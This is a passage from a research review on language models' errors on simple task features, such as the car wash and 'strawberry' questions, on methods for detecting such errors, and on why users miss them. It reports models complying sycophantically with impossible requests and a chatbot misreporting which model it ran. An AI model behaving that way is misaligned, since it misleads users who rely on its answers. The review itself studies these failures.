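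### Asking for the fact without the task

Wu and colleagues then tested whether the models had the knowledge they had failed to use. They took the cases of sycophantic compliance from four models and asked again with three different prompts. The first added a hint that the premise might be impossible and told the model to assess it before answering. The second told the model that the request was a trap. The third removed the task and asked only about the underlying fact. The table shows how often each prompt turned a failure into a strict pass. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows the share of each model's failures that the retest covered.

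| Model | Hint | Trap revealed | Fact alone | Failures retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.5% | about 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 92.9% | 92.8% | 90.1% | about 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1% | 95.5% | 94.1% | about 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 90.4% | 91.3% | about 21% |

All four models recovered in more than 90% of cases when the task was removed. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models' commonsense knowledge is suppressed rather than absent.

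This is convincing for the retested cases, but those were the easiest to recover. In each, the model had already mentioned the problem in its first response, so it had some of the knowledge. The retest left out the hard fails, in which the model never raised the problem. Whether the model had the knowledge is more doubtful in those cases. For Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1, the retest covered less than a quarter of all failures.

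The question about the fact alone was also leading. It stated the impossibility, such as that a slotted spoon can't hold water, and asked whether this was realistic, so a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads could pass. A fairer test would ask "Can you carry water in a slotted spoon?" and mix in similar questions whose answer is yes, such as one about a ladle.

Wu and colleagues also tried general instructions on all 1,145 requests. The most effective one told the model to check first whether the tools and conditions made the task possible, and to stop if they didn't. It raised GLM-5.1's avoidance rate from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. GLM-5.1's hard fails fell from 27.1% to 0.4%, but it still failed to avoid about 43% of the traps. The instruction evidently made the model more reliable at mentioning the problem than at acting on it.

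### Two prompt studies of the car wash question

Jo compared several prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the car wash question with a distance of 100 meters. One prompt used STAR, a framework for organizing job interview answers. It made the model describe the situation, task, action and result in that order, so the model had to state the goal before recommending anything. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo repeated that prompt on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and also put the framework inside a much longer prompt from a commercial interview-coaching product.

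| Model | Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Question alone | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role as an expert advisor | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role and facts about the user and car | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role and STAR | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Role and STAR | 20 of 20, then 100 of 100 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | STAR in the long prompt, first profile | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | STAR in the long prompt, second profile | 6 of 20 (30%) |

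The added facts included that the car was parked in the driveway, but the model still recommended walking most of the time. STAR succeeded without containing any facts about cars, which is good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 already had the knowledge it needed. The model also failed 20 times when given only the original question, and in 19 of those cases it corrected itself after being asked "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" Jo acknowledges that this follow-up question is leading.

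The samples are small, but the difference between 6 successes out of 20 with the added facts and 17 out of 20 with STAR is too large to be chance. The size of the effect is less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 12% to 54% for the added facts and from about 62% to 97% for STAR. Adding the facts to STAR gave 19 successes, and adding further background gave 20. Jo presents these as separate gains of 10 and 5 percentage points, but the first is a difference of two successful runs and the second a difference of one.

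Jo attributes the successes to the step in which the model states the task. In all 17 successes, the model had written a goal about getting the car to the car wash, and in the three failures it had written one about the person. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate that step. STAR also made the model write three other things, and no condition asked for the goal alone or for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The model may have written a goal about the car because it was already likely to answer correctly.

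The follow-up shows that a prompt can work in isolation but fail inside a real product. Jo suggests that instructions such as "Lead with specifics" made the model give its conclusion before reasoning. In one separate trial, the response began with "Short answer: Walk", then explained that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

That example may not be typical. In the 20 failures with the first profile, the model never mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, before or after giving its answer. The long prompt also limited answers to 30 to 60 words, gave the model the role of a job candidate, and added many other rules. Any of these could have caused the failures. Deleting only "Lead with specifics" and running the prompt again would directly test that instruction's effect.

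The follow-up also doesn't include runs of the question alone on Sonnet 4.6, so the newer model may account for part of the perfect score. Jo acknowledges that both studies use a single question, so STAR may not help with other questions.

### When a fix only makes the model more cautious

Every SaliTrap request is impossible, and the right answer to the car wash question is always to drive. A prompt that made a model reject every plan, or always recommend driving, would therefore appear to fix the problem completely. Step 5 above guards against this by testing a version in which the condition no longer applies.

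Li and colleagues built a set of 100 such pairs, with versions that differ by a few words at most. In one pair, the user has to move either a couch or a lamp, and that single word changes which option is sensible. For each version, at least four of five human raters had to agree on the answer. The table shows how often some of the ten models were right on each version:

| | Condition applies | Condition removed |
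|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% |
| Human raters | 96% | 90% |

All ten models did worse when the condition was removed. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that applied, but in 18% of runs on versions where the condition didn't apply, the model acted as though it did. The human figures somewhat overstate human performance, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to select the questions.

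They also tried three general prompts on four of the models, asking them to think step by step, list the necessary conditions, or break the goal into steps. They measured how much more often a model chose the cautious option when the condition applied than when it was removed. This gap clearly widened in only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, by about 4 percentage points. The models were already close to perfect when the condition applied, so they had little room to improve there. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt any fix tested only on questions with a hidden condition.

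A hint needs a control too, because any extra clause might change the answer. Li and colleagues compared hints such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" with irrelevant clauses of similar length, such as one about the couch's gray cover. The irrelevant clauses had almost no effect, so the models were responding to the content of the hints.

Each version of the question needs its own marking instructions. When Li and colleagues gave a model judge the same instructions, which included the unstated condition, for both versions, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the altered versions as wrong.

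### Letter counting and tokens

Counting letters is another easy task that models have often failed, but the suspected cause is different. The best-known example is the question of how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry". The answer is three, but older models often said two.

According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), the reason is that the model never receives the word as a sequence of letters. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which it has learned from how often pieces of text occur together. It might split "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and it passes each token to the model as a number. Different models split the word differently.

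This makes counting letters harder but not impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) includes a simple proof that the number of times a letter appears in a word is the sum of the times it appears in each of the word's tokens. For the letter "r" in "strawberry", that is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. A model could in principle store the letter counts of every token and add them up, so the question is whether it has learned to.

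There is good evidence that splitting words into tokens affects how well models do this kind of task. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked eight open-weight models to count all the characters in a word. Without reasoning mode, accuracy fell from 97.7% for English words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. With reasoning mode, it fell from 100% to 75%. Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, which could explain part of the drop.

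Comparing English words with random strings of the same length avoids that problem. Tokenizers split the random strings into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 characters per token compared with 3.2 for the words, so less of the spelling is hidden from the model. Most comparisons across the six tasks showed no clear difference, but of the 25 that did, 23 found the random strings easier. If unfamiliar text were the main difficulty, the random strings should have been harder.

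Models miscount letters only partly because the letters are hidden from them. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked small open models from 2024 whether a letter appeared one, two or three times in a word, and most did little better than guessing. The team then trained a simple classifier to predict the right count from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. At the last token of the word, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time in most layers, even though the model's answers were often wrong. Further analysis suggested that the final layers lowered the probability of the correct count.

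So these models may have had the information and failed to use it, much as in the car wash example. But a classifier can find information that the model never uses, and Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't give a complete causal explanation. They also tested only models with up to 9 billion parameters and required them to answer immediately.

A tester can partly separate the two causes by writing the word with spaces between the letters, so that each letter usually gets its own token. If the model then counts correctly, the original tokens were probably part of the problem. If it still fails, the counting itself is at fault, as in the earlier example where a model counted three a's in "a a b b a c c d a". *SubTokenTest* (2026) also warns that benchmarks often fail to distinguish weak knowledge of spelling from weak reasoning. In its tests of nine models, reasoning mode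 reduced the errors but used a very large number of tokens.

### How 2026 models handle "strawberry"

Leading models now usually get the original question right. In a single run by Opper AI in mid-2026, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all answered three. That is weak evidence that they can count letters in general, because the question is famous. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) presents screenshots as evidence that developers trained recent models on the question. It also gives examples from November 2025 in which small changes to the word still caused errors.

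In April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that ChatGPT could finally count the r's in "strawberry". Users soon found that it failed on "cranberry", which also has three. A reporter then tried both words on GPT-5.5 and got three for "strawberry" but two for "cranberry", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s* (2026). These were single attempts, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5, but changing the word is an easy way to check whether a model has learned more than the answer for one word.

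In September 2026, a widely shared video showed ChatGPT's voice mode repeatedly stating that "seventeen" has three e's, when it has four. It spelled the word correctly several times and still gave the wrong count, so the mistake can't be explained by a failure to know the spelling. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, reports that the app had told the user it was running GPT-6. An OpenAI employee later explained that the answers came from an older voice model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to a stronger model but hadn't done so. A tester who relied on what the app said it was running would have attributed the error to the wrong model.

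## Checking a single answer without an answer key

All the tests so far depend on someone who knows the right answer. A person who asks a model for advice usually doesn't, but still has to decide whether to trust the reply. That person, or the company running the product, can sample more answers and compare them, have a detector or a second model assess the answer, examine signals from the model's internal activity, or run a check outside the model. Researchers developed most of these methods to catch false facts, and success at that is weak evidence that a method also catches simple-feature errors.

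### Sampling several answers

A model with no firm basis for an answer will often give a different one when asked again. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) uses this to find false sentences in a long answer. The model answers the same prompt several more times, and the checker compares each sentence of the original with each new answer. A sentence that few of the new answers support is suspect. The original test used 20 new answers for each of 238 biographies that GPT-3 had written, and the method found false sentences better than methods based on the model's token probabilities. GPT-3 is now outdated, and the method takes a lot of computation, since checking a ten-sentence answer this way requires 20 more answers and 200 comparisons.

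Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turn the disagreement into a single number. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with the temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Another model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together.
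3. Find the share *p* of the answers in each group, and add up −*p* ln *p* over the groups.

In Wunderlich's car wash test, GPT-5 chose driving in seven of ten runs and walking in three. The semantic entropy of those answers is

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 nats.

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Some papers use base 2, which gives 0.88 for the same split, so a threshold from one paper may not suit another. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30 nats. Seven votes for walking and three for driving would also give 0.61, so a high score is a reason to check the answer but doesn't show which answer is right.

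Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models from 2023, using trivia, biomedical questions, other factual questions and school-level word problems. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an older entropy measure that treats every wording as a different answer and 0.5 for guessing. The word problems come closest to testing for errors on simple parts of a task, but most of the questions only required knowing a fact.

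Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, got somewhat lower figures for semantic entropy, between 0.66 and 0.78, for three small models from 2023 and 2024 answering factual questions. Training the models to vary their answers more raised the best figure to 0.84, but someone using a commercial chatbot can't train the model this way.

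The grouping step can cause false alarms. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when a television service began. Some answers gave the year and others the exact date, so the method put them in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer. Advice is also hard to group with a simple program. When Jo first scored the car wash answers by searching for "walk" and "drive", the program classed every answer that discussed both options as ambiguous. Using a model for the grouping avoids this but takes more computation, because ten unrelated answers require up to 45 comparisons in each direction.

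### When all ten answers are wrong

If all ten answers recommend walking, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. Ten correct answers also give 0, so the method can't distinguish a stable error from a right answer. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, and they explicitly exclude systematic failures of reasoning.

The car wash error is often systematic. Of the 48 models that gave the wrong answer at least once in Wunderlich's repeated runs, 33 gave it every time, so semantic entropy would have been above zero for only the other 15. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested the open model Qwen3-8B with five prompts, each with reasoning mode on and off. In four of the ten combinations, all 20 sampled runs recommended walking, and in the other six at least 85% did.

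Repeated sampling can miss an error even if the model doesn't make it every time. If a model wrongly recommends walking 95% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that all ten of ten samples will be wrong.

Models can also repeat false facts consistently. Li, Dai and Li found that about 12% of one model's hallucinations were identical across ten samples. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a much larger test, of 265,000 answers to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. On about three-quarters of the science questions, GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave the same answer in at least 80% of its 50 samples. Those answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 48% for all its majority answers, so high agreement added almost no information about whether an answer was right. These are hard exam questions, so the figures don't apply directly to errors on simple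 features of a task.

Sampling should work better on occasional errors, which are mostly the kind that the strongest models of late 2026 make on easy questions. If a model gets a question wrong 10% of the time and the runs are independent, the wrong answer will be the majority in ten samples only about once in 7,000 tries. A few repeats are therefore an effective check for such a model and take little compute.

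A user can reword the question without access to the model's internals, and this can expose what Kim and colleagues call a semantic illusion. But rewording doesn't reliably work on the car wash question. Li and colleagues tried six phrasings on seven models, and six of the models preferred walking, the wrong answer, for every phrasing.

Removing the distance moved every model toward driving, so a user could delete one detail at a time and see whether the advice changes. A change doesn't prove an error, because a detail can push a model toward the right answer as well as the wrong one (*When the Wrong Key Wins*, 2026). The user still has to judge whether that detail should matter.

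### A trained detector

A trained detector is a model that reads the request and the answer and labels the answer as sound or faulty. It needs only one extra model call, so it uses much less compute than sampling.

Xu and colleagues tested their detectors on errors that included some closely related to simple-feature errors, such as missed length limits and information left out of a summary, but not on missed unstated conditions. The table shows F1 scores for the larger detector with and without a relevant Wikipedia passage added to the input. They tested the added passage only on factual errors.

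| Error | Detector alone | With Wikipedia passage |
|---|---|---|
| Missed task requirement | 47 | – |
| Contradicts supplied text | 71 | – |
| Leaves out information | 71 | – |
| Adds unsupported material | 85 | – |
| Single false fact | 36 | 38 |
| Muddled facts | 27 | 52 |
| Invented person, thing or concept | 81 | 98 |

The weak result on missed requirements is a good reason to leave word counts and formats to a program.

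The detector also flagged about 14% of the sound answers. Half of the answers in the test set were faulty, but faults are rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of the alarms will be false. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are faulty and the detector catches 45 of them. It will also flag about 130 of the 950 sound answers, so about three-quarters of its alarms will be false. People may soon start to ignore all of them.

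The detector had 89% accuracy on the artificial errors in that test, but it did much worse on natural errors in FaithBench. FaithBench is an unusually hard set of model-written summaries, chosen because earlier detectors disagreed about them. The detector's balanced accuracy there was 52%, where guessing gives 50%. A simpler version that only decides whether an answer is faulty reached 58%.

### A second model

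A user can also give the question to a different model and see whether the answers match. This helps only if the two models make different mistakes. In Wunderlich's first round, 42 of the 53 models recommended walking. If one of those 42 had given the original answer, a second model picked at random from the other 52 would have agreed with it 79% of the time. Wu and colleagues printed sample answers in which Gemini and DeepSeek, models from different companies, both recommended walking.

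Part of that agreement comes from so many models being wrong. To look for shared errors beyond this, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both missed a multiple-choice question. Across 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. In a set of 349 open models, sharing a developer or a base architecture raised the agreement by about 7 or 8 percentage points. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Most of these models predate 2025, and the questions tested general knowledge. On a question with two possible answers, such as whether to walk or drive, two models that are both wrong always agree.

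Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much this weakens a second check. Suppose two models wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, 1% of false claims are accepted by both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, that share rises to 4.2%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the share to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a second model that accepts only 5% of false claims reduces it to 2.9%.

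The correlations in this example are the averages Gorbett and colleagues found for same-family and different-family pairs. They studied 15 open models, using one kind of classifier to read each model's internal activity. Actual false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind of classifier, it was slightly higher across families. So there is good evidence that models of the same family share more errors, but choosing a checker from another family removes few of those shared errors, and choosing a more accurate checker is usually better.

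Adding more models doesn't help much either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine model judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

Without an answer key, a user can catch some shared errors by asking the model about a claim and its opposite in separate conversations. A model that accepts both "The user should walk" and "The user should drive" must be wrong about one of them. When Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the written answers, depending on the dataset. The check can't detect an error when a model consistently accepts the wrong claim and rejects the right one.

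Some of the claims in that study were as simple as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two." On the dataset that includes them, when a typical pair of models both accepted a claim, it was false less than 3% of the time. A second model may therefore be a decent check when the answer states the simple feature outright. The evidence is much less encouraging for the car wash question, which doesn't state it.

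### Signals from inside the model

A *probe* is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is wrong. Once trained, it takes very little computation per answer because it needs no extra samples. But training requires labeled examples and access to the activations, so the method suits developers and people who run open models.

Probes often work well only on the kind of question they were trained on. The probes in Preiß's *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) reached an F1 score of up to 0.82 on one set of false facts, but they did not transfer well to other sets or precisely locate the false part of a text. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier to find false claims that two models had both accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar datasets and about 0.65 on new ones. If false alarms rise sharply after a change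 of topic, the probe has probably stopped working.

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) proposes a different internal signal, based on gradients, to detect errors that a model repeats every time. These errors are false facts too.

Jo's study of Qwen3-8B is a rare attempt to detect a simple-feature error from a model's internal state. It used an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. Just before Qwen3-8B wrote its recommendation, the oracle predicted "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%). It predicted "walk" only 17% of the time on unrelated material, so it was probably detecting a real signal in the activations.

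The oracle would have failed as an error detector, however, because it predicted "walk" in 10 of the 16 runs that ended in the wrong answer and in 5 of the 6 that ended in the right one. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it late. The oracle was also very sensitive to wording. Even when the activations came from the recommendation itself, it identified "walk" in only 2 of 16 runs when given an open question about the coming answer, compared with 11 when the question named both options. The samples are small, and Jo calls the results preliminary.

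### A check outside the model

Code, a calculator or a source document doesn't share the model's errors, so an outside check can catch a mistake that the model repeats every time. ChatGPT's voice mode kept counting three e's in "seventeen", but one line of code returns the correct count of four. The code takes almost no computing power to run, but if a model writes it, someone should confirm that it counts the right thing. For example, they should check whether it treats a hyphenated term as one word or two.

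Checking facts requires a trustworthy text to compare them with, and the check is only as reliable as the passage used. In Xu and colleagues' test, adding a Wikipedia passage nearly doubled the detector's score on muddled facts but hardly changed it on single false facts. A summary can be checked against the text it summarizes, and the main drawback is the time needed to compare each sentence with that text.

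These checks don't catch a missing condition that nobody has written down. A map would confirm that the car wash is 50 meters away and that the walk takes under a minute, so the advice to walk would pass. The user first has to list what must be true for the goal to be met, preferably before reading the answer. A model can draft this list in a new conversation, but it may miss the same condition again.

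### Matching the check to the error

| Error | Check to try first | Cost | Signs that the check is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed format | A program that tests each stated rule | Almost nothing per answer, after someone writes the rules | It rejects answers over stray formatting marks, or passes answers with useless content |
| Unfaithful summary | Comparison with the source, with a trained detector to choose what to read first | One model call, plus reading time | Most flagged summaries are sound, or spot checks find errors in unflagged ones |
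| False fact | A reliable reference, with repeated sampling to choose which facts to look up | One search per fact, and about ten extra answers plus comparisons for sampling | Samples differ only in detail, such as a year and a full date, or they all agree on something the reference contradicts |
| Miscount | Code or a calculator | Almost nothing | The code counts something other than what the user meant |
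| Unstated condition of the goal | A list of what the goal requires, written before reading the answer | A few minutes of a person's time, or one model call plus a review | The list repeats only what the request states, or includes conditions that don't apply and so rejects good plans |

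## Why users overlook these errors

People can spot many simple-feature errors by looking at the relevant part of the answer, without a detector or outside check. Users still accept such answers because they are reading to find out what to do, not looking for a mistake. Someone who sees the car wash answer in a collection of AI blunders already knows that it is wrong and only has to work out why, but the person who asked the question wants to know whether to walk, and the answer seems to settle that.

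Users may overlook these errors for several plausible reasons. They may expect the model to get the easy part right, a fluent explanation may make the answer seem more reliable than it is, or they may lack the source or the time to check the answer against it. More than one of these causes can apply at once, but they need different remedies. For example, learning about a model's odd mistakes can correct a user's false expectation, but it doesn't give the user time to check the source.

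### Invisible failures

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) is the largest study of how users respond to bad answers. It defines an invisible failure as one where something went wrong in a conversation but the user gave no overt sign of it. The study uses 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who shared them in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. The chats date from April 2023 to May 2024 and were mostly with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the failure rates describe older models.

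Of the 100,000 conversations, 62,557 contained some kind of failure:

| Type of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |

"Failure" here covers much more than simple-feature errors, but two of the common types are close to them. In a "confidence trap", the model gives false information with certainty and the user accepts it. In a "silent mismatch", the model works toward a different goal from the user's, but its answer is plausible enough that the user doesn't object. The most frequent type is the "walkaway", in which the conversation stops with the user's problem unsolved.

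Claude Opus 4.6 assigned these labels in two stages. First, it and two other models tagged each conversation with signals from a list of 63, such as the user expressing frustration or the AI acknowledging a correction. Opus then classified whether there had been a failure and whether it was visible, using a short report of the tags without the conversation itself.

Potts and Sudhof chose this method because it made two models agree more often. On a sample of 10,000 conversations, Opus and GPT-5.4 gave the same failure label 94% of the time when they worked from the tags, compared with 86% when they read the conversations directly. But both models worked from the same report, which would raise agreement whether or not the tags were right. Nobody asked the users what they thought, and agreement between models can't show it.

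Users may therefore have noticed some of the invisible failures. A user who spots the mistake and closes the window leaves the same record as one who believes the answer. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message, so there was no later message in which to object. In the longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. The share of failures that users missed is probably well below 79%.

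Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the newer models. Potts and Sudhof also report that the vast majority of the remaining failures were invisible, which was almost inevitable because no user was there to react to the new answers. The rerun is good evidence that failures have become rarer, but it shows almost nothing about whether people now notice them.

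### Do skilled users notice more?

In April 2026, the same two researchers published a follow-up, *A paradox of AI fluency*, which compares users by their skill with AI. It covers conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. The main analysis excludes two large groups of nearly identical chats and uses 20,969 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the user's fluency in each conversation as minimal, low, moderate or high.

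| | Minimal fluency | High fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Average task complexity, from 1 to 5 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Failures that were invisible | 85.6% | 22.1% |
| Conversations with an invisible failure | about 21% | about 14% |

The contrast is much smaller in the last row, which multiplies the two rows above it. Fluent users had more failures, at least partly because they attempted harder tasks. Most of those failures were visible, but a conversation with a highly fluent user was only about a third less likely to contain an invisible failure.

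The link between users' fluency and visible failures is partly circular. Under the grading instructions, passively accepting an answer lowered a user's fluency grade, and repeated refinement raised it. A user who objects to a bad answer therefore gets a higher grade and also makes the failure visible. Potts and Sudhof found that fluency still predicted visible failures after they adjusted for conversation length and task complexity, but this adjustment doesn't remove the circularity. A fairer test would measure users' skill before the conversation starts.

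### Expecting the easy part to be right

Users who assume that a model can add because it is good at calculus will check the hard parts of an answer and skip the easy ones.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers looked for pairs that would change it.

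People sometimes wrongly inferred that a model could do a simple task. Those who saw a correct answer to an economics problem about saving and income became more confident that the model could work out a short arithmetic expression, but Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of soccer players who swapped positions in one question but failed another with almost the same wording.

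Vafa and colleagues point out that a more capable model can therefore do worse in practice. Suppose one model can only do arithmetic. Its user knows this and asks it nothing else, so all its answers are right. A second model can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. Its user sees it solve some advanced problems, assumes that it can do all mathematics, and asks it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus questions. It gets the single-variable calculus questions wrong, which are a third of the total.

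They also tried to measure this effect in eight models. They assumed that a user relies on a model only above a confidence threshold, which determines how heavily wrong answers count, as in the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues. Of the eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best at the 50% threshold and worst at the 99% threshold. However, the scores at 99% were close: 0.379 for GPT-4 and between 0.381 and 0.392 for the other seven. The expectations also came from a program trained on survey answers, not directly from people. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that stronger models mislead users more, and the individual examples are more convincing.

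*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) did not find that errors on easy tasks reduced trust more than errors on hard ones. This is contrary to what we would expect if people assume models are reliable on easy tasks. In the study, 577 US adults each watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple to complex, and saw it fail on one, three or five of them. Some participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and others on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a $0.50 reward each time it succeeded.

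Bids clearly fell as errors increased, averaging $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The difficulty of the failed tasks made little difference to the average bid, which was $0.23 after errors on easy tasks and $0.25 after errors on hard ones. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a real gap of a few cents, about as large as the effect of two extra errors.

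Some results also suggested that easy errors matter. Easy errors lowered participants' stated expectations of AI more than hard ones did, though the difference was significant only on a one-sided test. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never followed AI-related material bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones.

Because participants were told which diagrams had failed, the experiment measured how people respond to easy errors they know about, not whether they notice them. It therefore doesn't contradict the idea that users skip the easy parts. It is evidence, though, against the hope that one embarrassing mistake, such as the car wash answer, will make users much more careful with the next supplier report.

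### How explanations raise confidence

There is more direct evidence that explanations affect users' judgment. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. The answers were to academic multiple-choice questions and short trivia questions, and came from three models released before 2025.

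In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. When the team compared a right answer with a wrong one, participants had rated the right one higher about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained information about which answers were doubtful that was missing from the explanations.

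In the second experiment, the other 179 participants saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. For one of the models, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Participants trusted the long explanations more than the short ones, and the short ones more than the bare answers, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The corresponding figures were 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

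Most participants didn't know the subjects, and the researchers told those given trivia questions not to look anything up. Without other evidence, it was natural for them to judge by the text. The result applies best to users who can't check the answer, and less clearly to those who could see the mistake by looking.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice mistakes that they could in principle find in the material they are given. They showed 800 people a picture and a short description of a social situation, along with a model's verdict on whether the behavior was acceptable and its explanation. Some explanations were sound, and the researchers had put a single kind of flaw into the others. Each person read one explanation and answered whether it contained a factual or logical error.

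| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers found contradictions and invented details about two-thirds of the time but missed most of the omissions. They would probably catch fewer errors in ordinary use, where nobody asks them whether there is one. Some readers may not have been careless, but may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state. Still, the difference makes sense, because a contradiction gives the reader two statements to compare, while an omission leaves nothing on the page to notice. The missing warranty period in the supplier report and the car that stays at home are hard to notice for the same reason.

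A confident tone made readers less likely to report an error. They reported one in 50.4% of explanations with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. These averages seem to include explanations without errors, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. Tone had almost no effect on how much readers agreed with the verdict or trusted the model, so a survey that asked only about trust would have missed the effect.

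People who agreed with the verdict were also somewhat less likely to report an error. Park and colleagues do not claim that agreement makes people read less closely, because finding an error could instead have led them to disagree.

### No source, or no time

Some answers are much easier to check than others, and whether users notice an error depends more on this than on how hard the question was. The best evidence comes from the second human study by Zhou and colleagues, whose tests of 32 older models found errors at almost every level of difficulty. Participants saw questions with model outputs and marked each output as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or chose "unsure". The dangerous mistake was to mark a wrong answer as correct.

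Participants often overlooked wrong answers. If people could reliably catch errors on easy questions, each kind of task would have a safe range where either the model was right or the user noticed the error. Zhou and colleagues found such a range only for easy additions and for a somewhat wider range of anagrams. They attribute this to how easy these answers are to check. Unscrambling "ngiotuq" takes most people a while, but anyone given the answer "quoting" can compare the letters in seconds.

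Participants also didn't reject more answers as the questions got harder, although they could tell which questions were hard. These mistakes come from older models, but people's ability to check an answer has probably changed much less than the models have.

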